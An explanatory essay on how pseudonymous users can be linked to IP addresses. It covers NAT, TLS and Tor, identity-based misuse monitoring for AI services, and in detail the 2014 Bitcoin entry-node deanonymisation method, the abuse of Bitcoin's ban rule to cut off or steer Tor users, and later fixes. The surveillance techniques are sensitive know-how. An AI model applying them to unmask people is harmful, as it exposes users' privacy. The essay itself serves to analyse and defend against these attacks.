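# Linking pseudonymous AI users to IP addresses, and what it means for identity checks

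## What do pseudonyms, IP addresses and identity checks have to do with one another?

A pseudonym is a stable label for someone that doesn't state who they are. Examples include a Bitcoin address and the account name a programmer uses with an AI model. An IP address is the number other computers use to reach a device on the internet, or a connection that several devices share. Linkage is evidence that ties a pseudonym to an IP address, and it matters because an IP address often narrows down who the person is.

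*Deanonymisation of clients in Bitcoin P2P network* (Biryukov, Khovratovich and Pustogarov, 2014) showed that a few ordinary computers on the Bitcoin network could link users' pseudonyms to their IP addresses. AI companies have since begun to verify the identities of some of their customers. They want to trace misuse of their models, such as help with a cyberattack, to a person or organisation, stop it, and keep the same customer from returning under a new name. An identity check ties an account to a name, whereas linkage ties it to an internet connection. Whether linkage could interfere with identity checks depends on who can see what, which in turn depends on how the internet carries messages.

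### What an IP address shows

Data crosses the internet in small blocks called packets, each carrying the IP addresses of its sender and receiver. The Tor Project's *About Tor*, which explains the charity's anonymity software, compares packets to letters in the post. Every router reads the destination and passes the packet on, so whoever runs the router can learn that the two addresses are in contact. The sender's internet provider carries all of the sender's packets and could build a complete profile of their internet use. The server at the far end also sees a source address, which it needs in order to reply.

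An IP address reveals a connection's approximate location. For example, the Tor Project's *Servers* page looks up a country and a network operator for each address to estimate how widely Tor's machines are spread, and it presents the result as an approximation.

An IP address does not identify a person. In most homes, several people share one connection. The home router performs network address translation (NAT). It gives each phone and laptop a private address that has no meaning outside the house, and rewrites outgoing packets so that they all appear to come from one public address. Many internet providers then use carrier-grade NAT, which does the same on a larger scale and puts many households behind a single public address. *One IP address, many users*, a 2025 analysis by Giotsas and Fayed for the network company Cloudflare, traces this to a shortage of addresses in the older format,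 IPv4. IPv4 allows only 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. Hundreds or even thousands of users can now share one IPv4 address, an arrangement they did not choose and generally do not know about.

Africa and South Asia have the most users per address, because organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago. This matters to anyone who blames an address for what one of its users does. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise carrier-grade NAT from traffic patterns, using about 200,000 carrier-grade NAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and close to 900,000 addresses that serve a single subscriber. It reached 98% accuracy, but networks do not disclose which addresses they share, so that figure depends on the quality of the labels the two researchers assembled.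 They then examined how Cloudflare's customers treat the shared addresses. The median share of requests that looked automated was almost the same behind carrier-grade NAT (4.8%) as elsewhere (4.7%), and the mean share was lower (7% against 13.1%). Yet the customers capped the number of requests from the shared addresses three times as often.

*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) defines an anonymity set as a group of individuals whom a particular observer cannot tell apart. The set behind an IP address might be a family of four on a home connection, or as many people as live in a small town if the provider uses carrier-grade NAT. The set shrinks as the observer combines the address with other information, such as the time of day or the quirks of a particular device. The Bitcoin researchers, for example, could tell apart users who shared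 one public address. Providers also reassign addresses, so getting from an address to a subscriber's name takes the provider's own records and an exact time. Even then, the subscriber may not be the person who was typing.

### What encryption hides, and what Tor adds

Encryption limits who can read a message but does much less to hide that someone sent one. Traffic to websites and AI services normally runs under TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses. When someone calls an AI model, TLS encrypts the question, the answer and the API key, a secret string that a program sends to show which account it is acting for. TLS leaves the two IP addresses visible, because routers need them, along with the size and timing of the packets.

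Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from the timing, size and direction of messages without reading them. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current text of the standard, states that TLS is vulnerable to it. Traffic analysis is easiest against services with a small set of possible messages, such as a video server with a fixed catalogue, but it can yield usable information in more complicated cases too. TLS lets each application choose whether to pad its messages with filler so that their length reveals less, but a robust defence is likely to slow the connection and add traffic.

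A program that opens a TLS connection normally sends the site's name unencrypted, because one machine may host many sites. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a March 2026 standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, describes a way to encrypt the name. An observer then learns which hosting company the user is contacting, but not which of its hosted sites. The protection fails if the user's computer looks up the site's name without encryption, or if the server's IP address belongs to that site alone. An internet provider may well know, therefore, that a customer uses a certain AI service, even though it can't read the messages they exchange.

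Tor hides users' IP addresses from the services they visit by sending their traffic through volunteer-run computers called relays. There are about 10,000 relays, by the live count on 1AEO's *Tor Network Health Dashboard*. The user's software picks a path through three of them and wraps the traffic in a separate layer of encryption for each. Whoever runs the first relay can see the user's IP address but not the destination. Whoever runs the last, called the exit relay, can see the destination but not the user's address, and the destination receives the exit relay's address instead. About 2,800 relays can serve as exits. The list of relays is public, so a service can tell that a visitor is using Tor, but not where they are connecting from. A VPN or an ordinary proxy also replaces the user's address, but the single company that runs it can see both the user and the destination.

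Tor's protection depends on nobody watching both ends of the path. Someone who does can match the traffic going in with the traffic coming out by timing and volume, and the Tor Project acknowledges that researchers know of no practical low-latency design that reliably prevents this. By its calculation, if an observer watches *c* of the network's *n* relays and a user picks a new entry and exit each time, the chance that the observer watches both is about (*c*/*n*)². For an observer who watches a tenth of the relays, that is 1% for any one path, but the chance of at least one match over a hundred paths is about 63%. To reduce this risk, Tor has each user stick to a few entry relays. With probability on the order of (*n* − *c*)/*n*, or roughly 90% in this example, the observer is not watching those relays and never sees the user's end. The remaining users are more exposed than before, because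 the observer sees more of their traffic than if they kept changing entry relays.

A network operator that carries traffic both into and out of Tor can see both ends without running any relays. *Who Carries Tor?*, a 2026 paper covering 2015 to 2025, found persistent concentration in a small number of such operators. One of them, SURF, passed 50% in 2024 on the paper's index of how far traffic leaving Tor depends on a single network. These findings concern the opportunity to match users to destinations, and do not mean that SURF or anyone else has done so.

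Tor hides a user's IP address from a service, but it doesn't remove identifying information that the user sends. If someone logs in to an account or sends an API key through Tor, the login or key still identifies the account to the service.

### Strangers who relay, and a company that receives

Bitcoin runs on a peer-to-peer network. Participants' computers connect to one another directly instead of through a central machine, and they relay messages for strangers. When a user makes a payment, their computer sends it to a few others, which check it and pass it on until the whole network has a copy. The full history of transactions is public, so anyone can read the payment and the pseudonyms in it.

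The public history contains no IP addresses, but every participant's computer keeps a list of the addresses it is connected to. Anyone may join, so strangers can collect IP addresses to use for linkage. Linking a payment to an address still takes some work, because the neighbouring computer that sends the payment may have made it or may only be passing it on. In 2014, about nine in ten of the network's roughly 100,000 computers were also behind NAT or a firewall, so outsiders could not open a connection to them.

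An AI service reached through an API (an application programming interface, which programs use to send requests) is a client-server system, in which every customer sends requests to one company and no customer handles another's traffic. A stranger who opens an account sees only their own requests and the replies. The company receives each request with an API key and a source address, so it can link the two through ordinary record-keeping.

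The IP address an AI company records may reveal little about the user. It may belong to a Tor exit relay, a VPN, or an internet provider's carrier-grade NAT. API requests also often come from a rented server in a data centre, so the address doesn't show where the person responsible is. If the request comes through another firm's app, the AI company may see only that firm's API key and server.

Three observers, then, are worth keeping apart:

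- A participant in a peer-to-peer network sees the messages that others relay and the IP addresses of the computers directly connected to its own.
- An on-path observer, such as an internet provider, sees IP addresses and the size, timing and direction of encrypted traffic, but not the account, the key or the content.
- The service itself sees the account, the content and the IP address from which each request reaches it.

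These observers differ in whether they have permission, as well as in what they see. Cooper and colleagues count the recipient of a message, and any intermediary that has to handle it, as observers with at least tacit permission. They use "eavesdropper" only for someone who listens without permission. An AI company that records its customers' IP addresses is observing traffic they sent to it, whereas a stranger who worked out the same addresses from outside would be intruding.

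### The five steps of identity-based monitoring

Know-your-customer (KYC), which banks developed, is the duty or practice of verifying who a customer is before or during service. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government extend it to companies that rent out the computing power for training the most capable AI models. Those companies would check identities, look for fraud, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales because a cloud company can suspend a customer's access at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after export.

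Their proposal concerned the development of models, and they set aside the question of who uses a model once it is finished. But a company that sells access to a model through an API can apply much the same idea to its own customers. Identity-based misuse monitoring, in that setting, means tying the use of AI to a verified person or organisation so that the company can trace misuse, stop it and keep it from recurring. It comes down to five steps:

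1. Verify the customer: the company establishes which person or organisation it is dealing with.
2. Bind the account: it attaches that identity to an account and to the account's API keys, so that it can hold the customer answerable for what the keys do.
3. Log use: it keeps records of requests, with the account, the time and, if it chooses, the IP address.
4. Detect misuse: software or staff look through the use for signs of harm, such as repeated attempts to get help with an attack.
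5. Enforce: the company warns, restricts or bans the customer, reports the matter where it should, and tries to prevent a return under another account.

Each step depends on the ones before it. A careful identity check does little good if the customer can lend the API key to somebody else, and a ban won't do much to keep someone out if they can pass the check again under a borrowed name. The IP address is one of the things recorded at the logging step, and a company can verify a customer and bind an account without it.

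An outsider who learned a customer's IP address might do the customer real harm without changing the company's record of who the customer is. Monitoring can fail even when no outsider has linked an account to an IP address, for example when a verified customer sells a key. We therefore need to ask separately who can link an account to an IP address and whether that link weakens any of the five steps.

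## How did researchers link Bitcoin pseudonyms to IP addresses behind NAT?

A stranger with a few rented computers could link Bitcoin pseudonyms to IP addresses. The hard part was telling whether the computer that delivered a payment had created it or was only relaying it.

A listener also couldn't see most users' IP addresses. Researchers call a Bitcoin computer a server if outsiders can open a connection to it, and a client if they can't. In 2014, only about 8,000 of the network's roughly 100,000 computers were servers. A client behind NAT sent its payments through servers, so a listener saw a server's IP address instead of the client's.

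### An earlier study that reached only servers

The simplest guess is that the first computer to pass on a payment made it. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky suggested this in 2011, and Koshy, Koshy and McDaniel (2014) tried it on the real network in *An Analysis of Anonymity in Bitcoin Using P2P Network Traffic*. For five months, from July 2012 to January 2013, they ran a program that connected to every server it could find, typically about 2,700 at a time, and recorded 5.6 million payments and the IP addresses that had passed them on. They set aside 1.5 million payments that drew on more than one pseudonym, because several people can make such a payment together. Further pruning left 3.9 million.

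The researchers guessed the owner's IP address for each payment, then looked for pseudonyms repeatedly matched to the same IP address. They kept a pairing only if it had come up at least five times and the IP address accounted for more than half of the pseudonym's payments. This left 1,162 pseudonyms. Only 178 of them came from payments that had spread through the network normally, although such payments made up more than nine-tenths of the traffic. The other 984 came from payments that only one computer passed on, which can happen when a payment is faulty and the neighbours reject it, or from payments that one computer kept resending while every other computer sent them once. Under the strictest thresholds, 252 pseudonyms remained, only one of which came from normal traffic.

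Koshy and colleagues offered two explanations for the poor yield from normal traffic. One was that many users took a new pseudonym for every payment, as Bitcoin's developers and others advised, and a pseudonym that appears only once gives no pattern to count. The other was that the first computer to relay a payment might not be the one that made it. They couldn't tell which explanation was right because they had no list of true owners to check against. Even with more data, the method could not have identified clients, because a client's payment reached the listener through a server, and the method attributed the payment to that server.

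### The entry nodes as a fingerprint

To identify Bitcoin clients, Biryukov and colleagues looked at which group of computers relayed a transaction early, rather than which single computer relayed it first.

When a client started up, it connected to eight servers, called its entry nodes. It kept these connections until the user restarted the program, replacing one only if it dropped. Everything the client sent entered the network through these nodes. With thousands of servers to choose from, two clients were very unlikely to have the same eight, so the set worked as a fingerprint for the client.

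To use the fingerprint, a listener connected to nearly all of the servers needed two observations. The first came when a client joined the network and sent its public IP address to its entry nodes, which forwarded it to some of their neighbours. By seeing which servers forwarded the address, the listener could learn some of the client's entry nodes. Other servers could forward the address too, so the researchers had to filter them out. The second observation came when a payment appeared. The listener noted which servers relayed it first and checked whether they included a known set of entry nodes. If they did, the pseudonym in the payment probably belonged to the client that had joined from the IP address linked to that set.

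The second observation depends on entry nodes reporting a payment to the listener before other servers do. An entry node receives the payment directly from the client and can report it at once, while any other server has to wait until an entry node has checked the payment and passed it along. Biryukov and colleagues counted four messages and one round of checks on the shortest route to the listener, against seven messages and two rounds on the next shortest. Bitcoin's software made this order somewhat less reliable, because it sent only about a quarter of payments to all eight entry nodes immediately. It sent the rest to one neighbour at a time, in random order and with short delays. The researchers still expected some entry nodes to report before other servers, and they needed only a few of the eight.

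NAT gave little protection because each person behind a shared address runs their own copy of the Bitcoin software, and each copy chooses its own entry nodes. In CoinDesk's *'Eavesdropping' Attack Can Unmask Up to 60% of Bitcoin Clients* (2014), a news report on the paper, Pustogarov gave the example of two people in the same office who share an address but have different entry nodes, which let the researchers tell them apart. A successful match therefore linked a pseudonym to an IP address and to one particular client among those sharing it.

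The fingerprint also linked pseudonyms to each other. Using a new pseudonym for each payment had hindered Koshy and colleagues, but all the payments a client made in one session left through the same entry nodes, regardless of pseudonym. A listener could therefore group them even if nothing in the public transaction history connected them. A VPN hid the user's own IP address but didn't prevent this grouping. The researchers found that the set of entry nodes was as stable with a commercial VPN, or one they ran themselves, as without a VPN. Free VPNs did disrupt it, because they dropped connections about every 20 minutes.

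The paper points out that encrypting Bitcoin's connections would not have helped either. The listener was a participant in the network rather than someone intercepting traffic, and other participants' software sent it the messages by design.

### The odds of a chance match

How many entry nodes does a listener have to know before the set points to one client? Biryukov and colleagues answered with a quick ratio for three nodes:

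(100,000 × 100,000) / 8,000³ = 10¹⁰ / (5.12 × 10¹¹) ≈ 0.02

The numerator is the number of pairs of computers in the network, and the denominator is the number of ways to choose three servers. If a listener knew three randomly chosen entry nodes for every computer, we would expect about 0.02 pairs in the whole network to share the same three, so there would probably be none.

The ratio is a little too favourable because it counts different orderings of the same three nodes separately and includes only one trio per client, though a set of eight contains 56. With both corrected, a given client has about a 0.4% chance of sharing three or more entry nodes with at least one other client, which is still low enough for the argument to work. The argument is much weaker for two nodes because, by the same calculation, a client would share two entry nodes with two or three other clients on average.

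A listener can also go wrong at the second observation, by matching a payment to an uninvolved client because three of that client's entry nodes happen to be among the first servers to report it. The researchers looked at the first ten servers to report each payment. Their formula puts the chance of an accidental match at about 3 in 100 million for any one client, or roughly 1 in 350 payments with 100,000 clients. They called this negligible. The formula assumes that the ten servers are a random draw, but a fast, well-connected server will be early for many payments. The true rate of false matches was therefore probably higher, though it would have to be much higher to make the method unreliable.

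### The test

In May 2014 the researchers tried the method on Bitcoin's test network, a separate copy of the system that developers use for experiments, which had between 230 and 250 servers. They ran clients that imitated several users, some behind the same public address and some behind different ones, and sent 424 payments. They also listened to the network and tried to work out which client had sent each payment. Because the payments were their own, they could check their results against the right answers, which Koshy and colleagues did not have.

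They first measured the head start by itself, assuming the listener already knew all eight entry nodes. The software had sent 104 of the payments to every entry node immediately. For 99% of these, at least three entry nodes were among the first ten servers to report. The figure was 70% for the other 320, which the software had sent to the entry nodes at staggered times. Across both groups, a listener who required three matching nodes could have linked at most about 77% of payments on this network, however well they had learned the fingerprints.

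When they then ran the whole method, they learned an average of six of each client's eight entry nodes and linked 59.9% of the payments to the correct IP address. They also correctly grouped all the payments each client made in a session. With fewer listening connections, they linked 41%.

These results are good evidence for the head start, which was the least certain part of the idea, but weaker evidence for uniqueness. Every imitated client had a distinct set of entry nodes, but there were only several clients, and a method that never confuses several might still confuse some among 100,000. We have to rely on the calculation for numbers that large. We also have to rely on it for shared addresses, because the researchers separated only a few users behind one address. Carrier-grade NAT can put hundreds behind one, although only some of those would be running Bitcoin software.

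### From the test network to the real one

The researchers did not run the attack on real users, for ethical reasons, so their figure for the real network is an estimate. On the test network, they held more connections to a typical server than all of its other users combined, which let them learn most of the entry nodes. The estimate for the real network is lower, mainly because real servers were busier and had fewer free connection slots. The researchers measured the number of free slots in April 2014 and concluded that a listener would learn any given entry node with a probability of about 0.34, compared with 0.86 on the test network.

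If each of the eight is an independent draw, the chance of learning exactly *R* of them is

P(*R*) = C(8, *R*) × 0.34^*R* × 0.66^(8 − *R*)

where C(8, *R*) is the number of ways to choose *R* nodes from eight. By this formula, the listener learns three or more entry nodes for about 55% of clients. Three of the known nodes must then be among the first to report the payment. The researchers had no measurements of that for the real network, so they used the ones from the test network. Combining the two, they estimated that a listener could link 11% of payments. At the time Bitcoin carried about 70,000 payments a day, which would mean about 7,700 links a day.

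The researchers estimated the cost at under 1,500 euros a month, including 1,250 for renting servers and 109 for outgoing traffic. The listener mostly receives data, which hosting companies usually don't charge for. If both estimates are right, each link would have cost less than one euro cent, so even a hobbyist could afford this kind of surveillance.

A listener could link more payments by accepting more errors or a greater risk of being noticed. In the published version of the paper, Biryukov and colleagues considered accepting a match on two entry nodes. This would identify the right client for 35% of payments, but each suggested client would have only about a 55% chance of being correct. Alternatively, a listener could approach the 60% rate from the test by taking up nearly all the free places on the real servers. Some ordinary users would then have trouble connecting, and people might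 notice.

### How far to trust the 11%

The researchers assumed that entry nodes would have the same head start on a network of 8,000 servers as on one of about 240, and acknowledged that only a full-scale attack could check this. When they compared the model with their test results, it predicted 43% where they had linked 41%, and 65.6% where they had linked 59.9%. This supports the model's structure, but the head-start measurements came from that same test network, so the agreement doesn't show whether they carry over to a different one.

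The 11% figure is also hard to reproduce, because putting the inputs printed in the appendix through the model's formula gives about 19%. Those inputs are more favourable than the 99% and 70% the researchers reported from the experiment, so the mistake may be in the table rather than the result. Either way, the figure is best read as about a tenth or a fifth, if the head start carries over.

The risk varied much more between users than the average suggests. Biryukov and colleagues calculated that a user would send nine payments on average before a listener learned their IP address, and Pustogarov gave CoinDesk a similar number. This assumes that each payment has an independent 11% chance of being linked. But the listener learns a client's entry nodes when the client joins, and by the formula above would learn fewer than three of them for about 45% of clients. Under the three-node rule, those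 clients could send any number of payments in the session without being linked, while others would be linked after two or three payments.

More recent work suggests that results from the test network may not carry over to the real one. In *Deanonymizing Bitcoin Transactions via Network Traffic Analysis with Semi-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) used a different method to try to distinguish the payments a server made from those it passed on. They trained a model on the traffic of one of their own servers and applied it to others. The model found between 82.5% and 92.5% of the payments that the other servers had made on the test network, but only 15% on the real network. The real servers differed more from one another in how many connections they had and how busy those connections were. One of them had made 20 payments itself and passed on at least 690 others that looked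 much like its own.

This doesn't refute the 2014 estimate, because a model trained to recognise one server's traffic may transfer badly for reasons that don't apply to a set of entry nodes. Zhang and colleagues also did much better on the real network with a second model that needed no labelled examples. With it, a listener holding a quarter of a server's incoming connections could find 57% of the server's own payments, and about half of the payments the model flagged were the server's. But the test network was a poor guide to the real one in their case, and the 2014 estimate relies heavily on the test network.

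Two groups have looked for links in real traffic, though neither used the entry-node method. For *A Bayesian approach to identify Bitcoin users* (2018), Juhász, Stéger and colleagues ran more than a hundred modified clients in the network for two months. They applied a probabilistic model of how payments spread, and reported identifying several thousand clients and linking their payments to geographical locations.

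Neudecker and Hartenstein were more pessimistic in *Could Network Information Facilitate Address Clustering in Bitcoin?*. They watched the network from July 2015 to November 2016 and applied strict conditions before naming any computer as a payment's likely source. For example, they discarded cases where the message would have had to travel faster than light does in fibre. They named a likely source for about 10% of 96.5 million payments, then compared those sources with groups of pseudonyms that the public transaction history suggests belong to one user. If the sources were right, each group should trace back to one or a few IP addresses. Only 5% to 8% of the groups, depending on the grouping method, showed a conspicuous tie to a single address, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

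That signal is real but small. It is more relevant to the older method of trusting the first computer to relay a transaction than to the entry-node fingerprint, because Neudecker and Hartenstein had two monitoring computers and did not try to learn clients' entry nodes. Many users would have looked unconnected to any one IP address anyway, because their internet provider kept changing it or because they paid through an online wallet. Nobody seems to have published a measured success rate for the entry-node method on the real network.

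The CoinDesk headline gave a figure of 60% for "Bitcoin clients" in general, but that result came from the test network. Bojja Venkatakrishnan, Fanti and Viswanath (2017), in *Dandelion*, a proposal for spreading payments more privately, credited the 2014 work with an accuracy of "up to 30%". They also suspected that better statistical methods would be more accurate, because the existing ones made little use of how the network's computers connect to one another. The 11% could therefore be too low as well as too high.

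It is unknown whether anyone used the method in a real attack. Pustogarov told CoinDesk that he sometimes saw many connections from one IP address to the Bitcoin servers he ran. He suspected that someone was attempting such an attack, but stressed that he had no firm evidence. Because of this suspicion, the researchers put the paper online before a conference had accepted it.

### An address and a session, not a name

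When the method worked, a listener learned that a certain pseudonym had made a payment from a client behind a certain IP address. To find the user's name, the listener would still need the internet provider's records, which police can demand but a hobbyist can't. A user who paid through an online wallet would have exposed only the wallet company's IP address. A Tor user would have exposed only the IP address of an exit relay, unless the listener had first blocked Tor users from the Bitcoin network.

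The fingerprint also changed over time. Servers sometimes go offline, and the researchers estimated that a client would lose one of its eight entry nodes after about two and a half hours and two after ten hours. (Their own client lost three in ten hours.) This hardly mattered within a session, because three nodes were enough for a match and a listener who kept linking a client's payments could follow the changes. But restarting the program gave the client a new set of entry nodes. An unchanged IP address would still link the old session to the new one, unless other Bitcoin users shared the address, in which case the listener could no longer tell which of them had returned.

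Bitcoin's public history keeps payments permanently. Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues warn that an observer who links a pseudonym to an IP address just once can connect that address to every payment the pseudonym has made or received. Users could limit this by changing pseudonyms often and mixing their coins with other people's, but few did. For the rest, one linked payment could expose years of others, including those made long before anyone was monitoring the network.

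## How was Bitcoin's ban rule turned against Tor, and what has been repaired?

Tor hid its users from the entry-node method, so Biryukov and colleagues looked for a way to cut Tor off from Bitcoin. They found one in a rule meant to protect Bitcoin's network from abuse.

Computers in the Bitcoin network sometimes receive faulty messages, sent by accident or on purpose, and waste effort checking them. In 2014, each computer kept penalty scores for other computers' misbehaviour. When a score reached 100, the computer keeping it refused all connections from the offender's IP address for 24 hours. Some faults earned 100 points at once. The computers had no way to authenticate one another, so they could identify an offender only by its IP address.

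Everyone who leaves Tor through the same exit relay shares that relay's address. If one of them misbehaved, the Bitcoin server banned the relay, and so everyone else using it. Tor had 1,008 exit relays at the time, so one person could block nearly all Tor users from a server for a day by misbehaving through each relay.

Biryukov and colleagues estimated that blocking Tor from every Bitcoin server would take a million connections and less than a gigabyte of data. (With 8,000 servers and 1,008 relays, the number of connections is closer to eight million, but the data would still fit in a gigabyte.) They tested this only on their own server, which they isolated from a set of exit relays.

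The researchers assumed that Tor users would then connect to Bitcoin directly, which would expose them to the linkage method, but someone with a strong reason to use Tor might have waited for the ban to expire. A ban across the whole network would also have been easy to notice, and the researchers acknowledged that a listener who wanted to stay hidden might prefer to leave Tor users alone.

The researchers suggested making each computer solve a puzzle, needing about 2³² computations, before it could connect. They estimated that getting all the exit relays banned from one server would then take about 2⁴⁵ computations, or several days on a PC. (Multiplying 2³² by the 1,008 exit relays gives only about 2⁴², an eighth as much.) Even on the lower figure, keeping thousands of servers closed to Tor would have taken thousands of PCs. But honest users would have had to solve the puzzles too. At the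 speed the researchers assumed, an ordinary PC would have needed about 40 seconds for each connection, and a client needs eight connections.

### Steering Tor users instead of blocking them

Two of the three researchers, Biryukov and Pustogarov, soon found a more worrying use for the rule. *Bitcoin over Tor isn't a good idea* (2014) showed that an attacker could get most exit relays banned but spare a few the attacker ran. Tor users could then reach Bitcoin only through those relays, or by happening to connect to a Bitcoin server the attacker also ran.

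Users would have had little reason to suspect an attack, because Tor tries another path when a connection fails. They would have experienced the bans as a delay, which the researchers estimated at two to five minutes on average. The researchers also estimated that the attack would cost under $2,500 a month. To check that the bans worked on the live network, they got about 7,500 Bitcoin servers, roughly all of those running, to ban an exit relay that the researchers ran themselves.

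Bitcoin traffic was unencrypted, so whoever ran the exit relay could read and alter it. They could link a user's payments across pseudonyms, hold payments back, and decide which parts of the public transaction history the user received. With help from someone who controlled 10% to 20% of the computing power that extends this history, they could also have shown Tor users a false history in which a merchant appeared to have received money that the real network never transferred. New entries would have arrived five to ten times more slowly than usual, so wallet software could eventually have detected the attack.

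Lightweight wallets, which don't keep the full history, were the most exposed to this kind of deception. Their developers had begun to include Tor by default, partly to protect users' connections from tampering.

Controlling the exit relay doesn't reveal the user's IP address. An attacker could get the address by also watching the user's end of the Tor path, but Biryukov and Pustogarov found another way. Bitcoin software keeps a list of other computers on the network, and an attacker could leave a recognisable mark in that list, much as a website leaves a cookie in a browser. If the user later connected to one of the attacker's servers without Tor, the mark would link the user's IP address to the payments made earlier through Tor.

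The researchers tested this on their own clients. Of the 100 entries that made up one mark, 36 remained after ten sessions over eight hours. In another test, 55% remained after a 24-hour break between two sessions. Either result would have been enough to recognise the client. Tor also sends several of a user's connections along the same path, so identifying someone by their Bitcoin traffic could expose the websites they were visiting at the same time.

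Banning exit relays had no effect on Bitcoin servers run as onion services, which accept connections inside the Tor network without an exit relay. But when the researchers collected more than a million Bitcoin addresses in August 2014, only 39 belonged to onion services that were online. They argued that an attacker could block so few, or outnumber them by running more onion services.

Biryukov and Pustogarov proposed several remedies. Bitcoin could encrypt and authenticate its connections, or its developers could maintain a list of trustworthy onion services. Each server could decide at random whether to apply the ban rule, so that any given Tor exit relay could always connect to about half the network. Some servers could exempt these relays from bans, but would then have no defence against attacks through Tor.

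### Why the ban rule stayed

The developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running a Bitcoin computer, knew about the problem by June 2014. They discuss changes in public on the website GitHub, many of them under usernames. In a discussion from that month, *Introduce whitelisted peers*, jgarzik wrote that the software needed to "DoS-ban a single Tor peer, not all of Tor". (DoS stands for denial of service, an attack that keeps a computer too busy to serve anyone else.) Another participant, dsnark, replied that a server can't tell apart the people who reach it through an onion service. Tor is designed to prevent servers from doing this, so a server can't penalize one of these users without penalizing all of them.

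A year later the developers considered a different approach, giving connections from Tor exit relays a lower priority. mikehearn (2015) proposed it in *Anti DoS*, which reported that someone had used Tor to attack a Bitcoin server run by another developer. Exit relays had taken up nearly all the server's connection slots, and it had stopped keeping up with new transactions. Under the proposal, a server with free slots would treat Tor connections like any others, while a full one would drop a Tor connection to make room for a direct one.

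Most objections were to singling out Tor. One developer, gmaxwell, pointed out that a built-in list of relays would soon be out of date and would penalise people who ran exits that couldn't reach Bitcoin. Others doubted that the change would stop a determined attacker, since a server accepted only about 125 connections and it was easy to find that many addresses elsewhere. To laanwj, who closed the discussion after a day, the list was discrimination based on anecdotes, and it would hurt legitimate users while attackers moved to hijacked home computers.

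These are good arguments against the list, but they don't justify the existing rule, which could be far harsher on Tor users. Under mikehearn's proposal, they would have lost their places only when a server was full, whereas the ban rule let one person have them refused everywhere. As the discussion closed, he warned that the rule "lets anyone switch off Tor for everyone". It stayed in place for another three and a half years.

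### From bans to discouragement

*net* (gmaxwell, 2018), a proposed change to Bitcoin Core's networking code, repaired the ban rule. The developers accepted it in January 2019 for version 0.18.0. The change let a server accept a connection from an address it had automatically banned, provided the server had places to spare. If the server filled up later, it would usually drop such connections first. It would still disconnect anyone who misbehaved again, and its owner could still ban an address by hand.

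The proposal argued mainly that automatic bans didn't work well, and it didn't mention Tor. Bans were chiefly meant to stop unhelpful computers, such as those following incompatible rules, from taking up connection slots that others could use, but a server can do that by disconnecting them when it needs the room. Bans were also meant to limit repeated abuse, but gmaxwell thought that "virtually any attacker can get a nearly unlimited supply of addresses". An honest user of a shared address usually can't, so bans hindered these users more than attackers. He noted that the change would also reduce the harm from mistaken bans.

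gmaxwell's change is close to what mikehearn had wanted in 2015. Both proposals let everyone in while there is room and use priority to decide who has to leave. But mikehearn would have lowered an address's priority because it belonged to Tor, whereas gmaxwell's change lowers it because of something someone at the address did.

Since version 0.20.1, from 2020, Bitcoin Core has called addresses under the milder penalty "discouraged". According to the release notes, they weren't strictly banned before either. *Replace automatic bans with discouragement filter* (sipa, 2020) stores these addresses in a compact filter that reliably holds the latest 50,000 and discards older ones as new ones arrive. The filter wrongly matches an innocent address about once in a million checks. A server also avoids opening connections to discouraged addresses and doesn't pass them on to other computers.

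Bitcoin Core 0.21.0 removed the setting that let owners change how much misbehaviour triggered the penalty. It also added support for the current type of onion service, because Tor was about to retire the old one.

Since the repair, an attacker can no longer shut Tor users out of Bitcoin servers just by getting exit relays discouraged, because a server with room still accepts connections from those relays. The attacker would also have to keep the servers nearly full, which takes many lasting connections to each of them instead of the few brief ones that were enough in 2014. Most servers had room when Biryukov and colleagues checked in April 2014, and about 60% let them open 50 connections at once.

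When a server is nearly full, though, people behind a discouraged relay are still worse off than others, even if they have done nothing wrong. In one respect they are also worse off than before, because discouragement has no fixed end. It lasts until the server restarts or enough newer addresses push the old one out, which could take much longer than 24 hours on a quiet server. The server's owner can't see which addresses are affected or clear just one of them.

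People who connect to a server's onion service are better protected. When a full server chooses which connections to drop, a change to Bitcoin Core protects up to a quarter of the candidates if they come through its onion service. Bitcoin ABC, a related project, later copied the change. The developers made it because Tor connections are slow, so a server that favoured fast ones would keep dropping them.

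### Who else shares an address

Penalizing a shared address also punishes people who did nothing wrong, and Tor is the clearest case. In the 2015 discussion, mikehearn listed exit relays, universities, VPNs and carrier-grade NAT as places where one malicious user, or one developer with a buggy program, could get everybody banned.

The same problem could also arise inside a single household or office. *bitcoind running as Tor hidden service*, a bug report closed in 2018, describes a Bitcoin server that received visitors through Tor software on another machine in the same local network. All of them appeared to come from that machine's address, so banning one locked out the rest. The only remedy was to exempt the address from bans, which left the server unable to ban any of its Tor visitors.

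The Tor Project nearly made this mistake with its own network. Traffic can leave Tor through an exit relay and then re-enter it, so a Tor relay may receive many connections from an exit relay's address. In *dos*, a ticket in the project's bug tracker, dgoulet (2018) pointed out that a new defence against denial of service therefore had to avoid blacklisting exit relays.

An address-based penalty can still make sense when a server is overloaded and has no better information. The harm to bystanders depends on how many people share the address, how easily the offender can move to another one, and whether the penalty excludes people or only gives them lower priority. Bitcoin's old rule did badly on all three for Tor users. The repair changed only the third, because Bitcoin still cannot reliably tell who is behind an address.

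### Dandelion, a defence Bitcoin turned down

Restoring access to Tor doesn't help people who don't use it, and the way their payments spread can still reveal where they started. Dandelion, proposed by Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, would have changed how everyone's payments spread. A new payment would first travel along a single path, from one computer to the next, until one of them broadcast it in the usual way.

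*BIP 156* (Denby, Miller and colleagues, 2017), the version written for Bitcoin, gives each computer on the path a 10% chance of starting the broadcast, so the path has about ten steps on average. The first computers to report the payment to a listener would then usually be neighbours of the computer that started the broadcast, so the sender's entry nodes would lose the head start that the 2014 method relied on.

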